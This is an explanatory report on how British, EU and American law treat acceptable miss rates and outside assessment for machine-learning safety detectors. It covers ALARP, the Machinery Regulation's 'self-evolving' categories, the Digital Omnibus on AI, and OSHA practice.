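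Britain's ALARP duty gives safety more weight than cost-benefit analysis does, since an operator may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose all the harm from a miss falls on people, and a miss is again 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Moving to the lowest threshold in the table adds 33,300 false alarms for each further miss avoided, so the move would fail a cost-benefit test. If "grossly" means ten times, the limit under ALARP is 100,000 false alarms per miss avoided, and the operator would have to make the move.

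ALARP also continues to apply after a plant has met a target, so the operator has to consider better cameras when they become cheap. But British law does not fix a ratio for gross disproportion, and an operator may not know which factor an inspector would accept until the inspection. At a factor of three, the limit in this example would be 30,000 false alarms, and the lowest threshold would no longer be compulsory.

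A fixed limit on risk protects each individual, however much other people gain. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 as the most a worker should normally face, and 1 in 10,000 as the limit for the public. The SIL calculation for the robot cell also began with a fixed limit on harm.

A ceiling alone can be very lax. Suppose that one missed battery in 1,000 starts a fire, and that each fire has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a particular worker. The ceiling for workers would then allow 10,000 missed batteries a year, which would start about ten fires. A plant just below that limit would have no reason to lower its threshold, even if doing so cost almost nothing. British regulators therefore combine the two approaches, with a ceiling on the risk to any individual and the ALARP duty below it.

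The fourth approach is to ask the people exposed to the risk. They can fairly claim a say in risks to their own bodies, and workers know things the analyst may not, such as which alerts everyone ignores by the end of a shift. British employers already have to consult employees about health and safety. A plant could show its workers something like the table of three thresholds and the extra picking each would involve.

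Workers' consent to a risk is a weak justification for it when refusing means losing their jobs. Firefighters and neighbours are also exposed, and a plant can't ask each of them. A majority might accept a risk that falls mainly on a few night-shift workers. Consultation is therefore more useful for checking the analyst's assumptions than as a substitute for a ceiling on risk.

The British combination seems the best suited of these approaches to a sorting line, because the ceiling protects individuals and ALARP requires cheap improvements even when the risk is below it. Someone outside the company still needs to check the figures, since a small change in the assumed chance of a fire can justify almost any threshold. Using human performance as the benchmark avoids arguing over those figures, but it does so by accepting whatever balance the existing workforce strikes.

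### What the Machinery Regulation requires

In the European Union (EU), manufacturers can make that check themselves for most machines, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. Manufacturers must assess the risks, meet the requirements and declare that they have done so. If they follow a harmonised standard, one that the EU has recognised for this purpose, authorities presume they have met the requirements it covers.

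The Regulation will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) gives 14 January, but a later correction moved the date, as a table by the compliance company IBF Solutions shows. The date was still 20 January in August 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks.

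Six categories of product need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a national government. Two of them involve machine learning. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and the other is machines with such a system built in. For these machines, the compulsory assessment covers only the built-in system.

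To put a category on this list, the Commission must find a serious potential risk, considering the likelihood of harm, its severity, the number of people exposed and their chances of avoiding it. At least one further condition must hold, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. These criteria do not include a maximum miss rate. The manufacturer proposes the rate, and a notified body can reject the manufacturer's reasoning.

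The operator can often change the number of acceptable misses later. A modification counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates or increases a risk, and it makes certain extra protective measures necessary, such as new guards that require changes to the safety control system. An operator who raises a detector's threshold to reduce false alarms may increase the risk without meeting all these conditions. A careful manufacturer would therefore limit the range of thresholds customers can select.

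It is also unclear how far a learned detector may replace a physical guard. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record a dispute over a revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine risk assessment. The revision would allow other solutions where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical. France argued that this appears incompatible with the Regulation's requirement for physical barriers. Others replied that guards should not be the only acceptable solution, and the group agreed that the revision needs more work.

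### Does a frozen model evolve?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, expected the Regulation's concepts of autonomy and self-learning to be easy to understand from a technical perspective. Companies have since disagreed about whether these concepts cover a model that stops learning before the manufacturer sells it.

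The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that the list covers frozen models too. In its view, the unpredictability that concerns regulators comes from the learned rule and remains after learning stops, because a frozen neural network still responds to situations that no programmer considered. Intertek sells assessments and would gain from this reading, but the argument fits the purpose of the list, since harmonised standards for learned safety functions are lacking for frozen models as well.

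The wording, however, suggests that a frozen classifier doesn't count, because it would be odd to call a model "self-evolving" when it no longer changes. If every trained model counted, the phrase "machine learning approaches" would have been enough.

ISO/IEC's guidance, however, allows continued learning only in components that cannot affect a safety function. Under the narrow reading, compulsory assessment would therefore apply only to safety components that the guidance already rules out, and would exclude almost all the learned systems that companies sell.

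The dispute over the meaning of "self-evolving" may matter less for devices that detect people. A second list in the Regulation includes protective devices of this kind, and manufacturers can assess products on that list themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standards for AI were yet available under the Regulation, so a frozen detector that stops a robot arm would probably need a notified body anyway. A battery classifier does not detect people, so the meaning of "self-evolving" could decide whether anyone outside the company examines it.

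Four industry associations, whose members make products such as construction equipment and machine tools, asked the Commission to delay the machine-learning categories by at least 24 months because the categories' meaning was unclear. The European Trade Union Confederation objected in November 2025 that assessment by a notified body is crucial for machines in these categories. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that the associations dropped their request for a delay in early 2026 without giving a reason.

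Official guidance has not yet settled the matter. The first chapters of the Commission's guide appeared in October 2026, but the drafting group had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding, so a court could still read the phrase differently.

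### The AI Act after the Omnibus

Until July 2026, a manufacturer of a learned safety component faced two overlapping laws, the AI Act and EU machinery law. The AI Act would have imposed its own duties on high-risk systems in machinery, including risk management and requirements for training data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these duties into machinery law when it took effect on 27 July 2026.

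The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's, including those on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The additions must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself starts to apply about 18 months earlier, so machines with AI will have to meet its general safety requirements in the meantime, possibly without the additions. Until harmonised standards for AI exist under machinery law, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

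The German machine builders' association, VDMA, had pressed for this move to reduce bureaucracy. The digital-rights group EDRi opposed it, objecting in *AI Omnibus deal* that it pushes AI in machinery towards sector rules instead of the AI Act's general ones. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, says in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that lawmakers received the amendment at short notice and disputed it for a long time. The Omnibus obliges the Commission to keep a level of protection consistent with the Act, but whether protection has weakened depends on requirements the Commission has not yet written.

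The dispute over frozen models also affects these duties. Under the AI Act's test, which still applies, a safety component in a product counts as high-risk only if the law requires a third-party assessment. If frozen models fall outside the Machinery Regulation's compulsory list, some may avoid both assessment by a notified body and the new AI requirements.

Manufacturers also have to decide what counts as a safety component. The European Union now excludes AI used only for purposes unrelated to safety, such as automation or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Cisek's company sells its X-ray equipment both for finding batteries and for checking the purity of sorted material. Finding batteries seems to fall within the definition, because the AI Act counts systems meant to prevent harm to people or property. Equipment used only to check purity would probably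 fall outside it.

The Machinery Regulation's definition is narrower, covering only danger to people. Draft Commission guidelines treat the two definitions as independent, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, so a component could qualify under one law and not the other.

### American practice

In the United States, no federal agency approves an industrial robot before an employer starts using it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard for robots. It applies general rules on guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance, and it enforces every employer's duty to remove recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. Manufacturers and employers can follow R15.06, a voluntary industry standard based on the international robot standard. An OSHA inspector can cite such a standard as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard.

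This lets companies introduce a better detector without waiting for permission, and the threat of penalties and lawsuits gives them a reason to be careful. But the manufacturer and the employer choose the operating point, and the first outsider to examine it may be an inspector or a lawyer, after someone has been hurt.

OSHA has tried requiring outside approval for one kind of safety sensor. Since 1988 it has allowed a light curtain to start the stroke of a mechanical press once the operator's hands are clear, but only if an approved third party validates the system. By 2004 no organisation had offered to do the validation, so employers could not use the method. The European system also depends on having enough notified bodies that can judge a learned detector.
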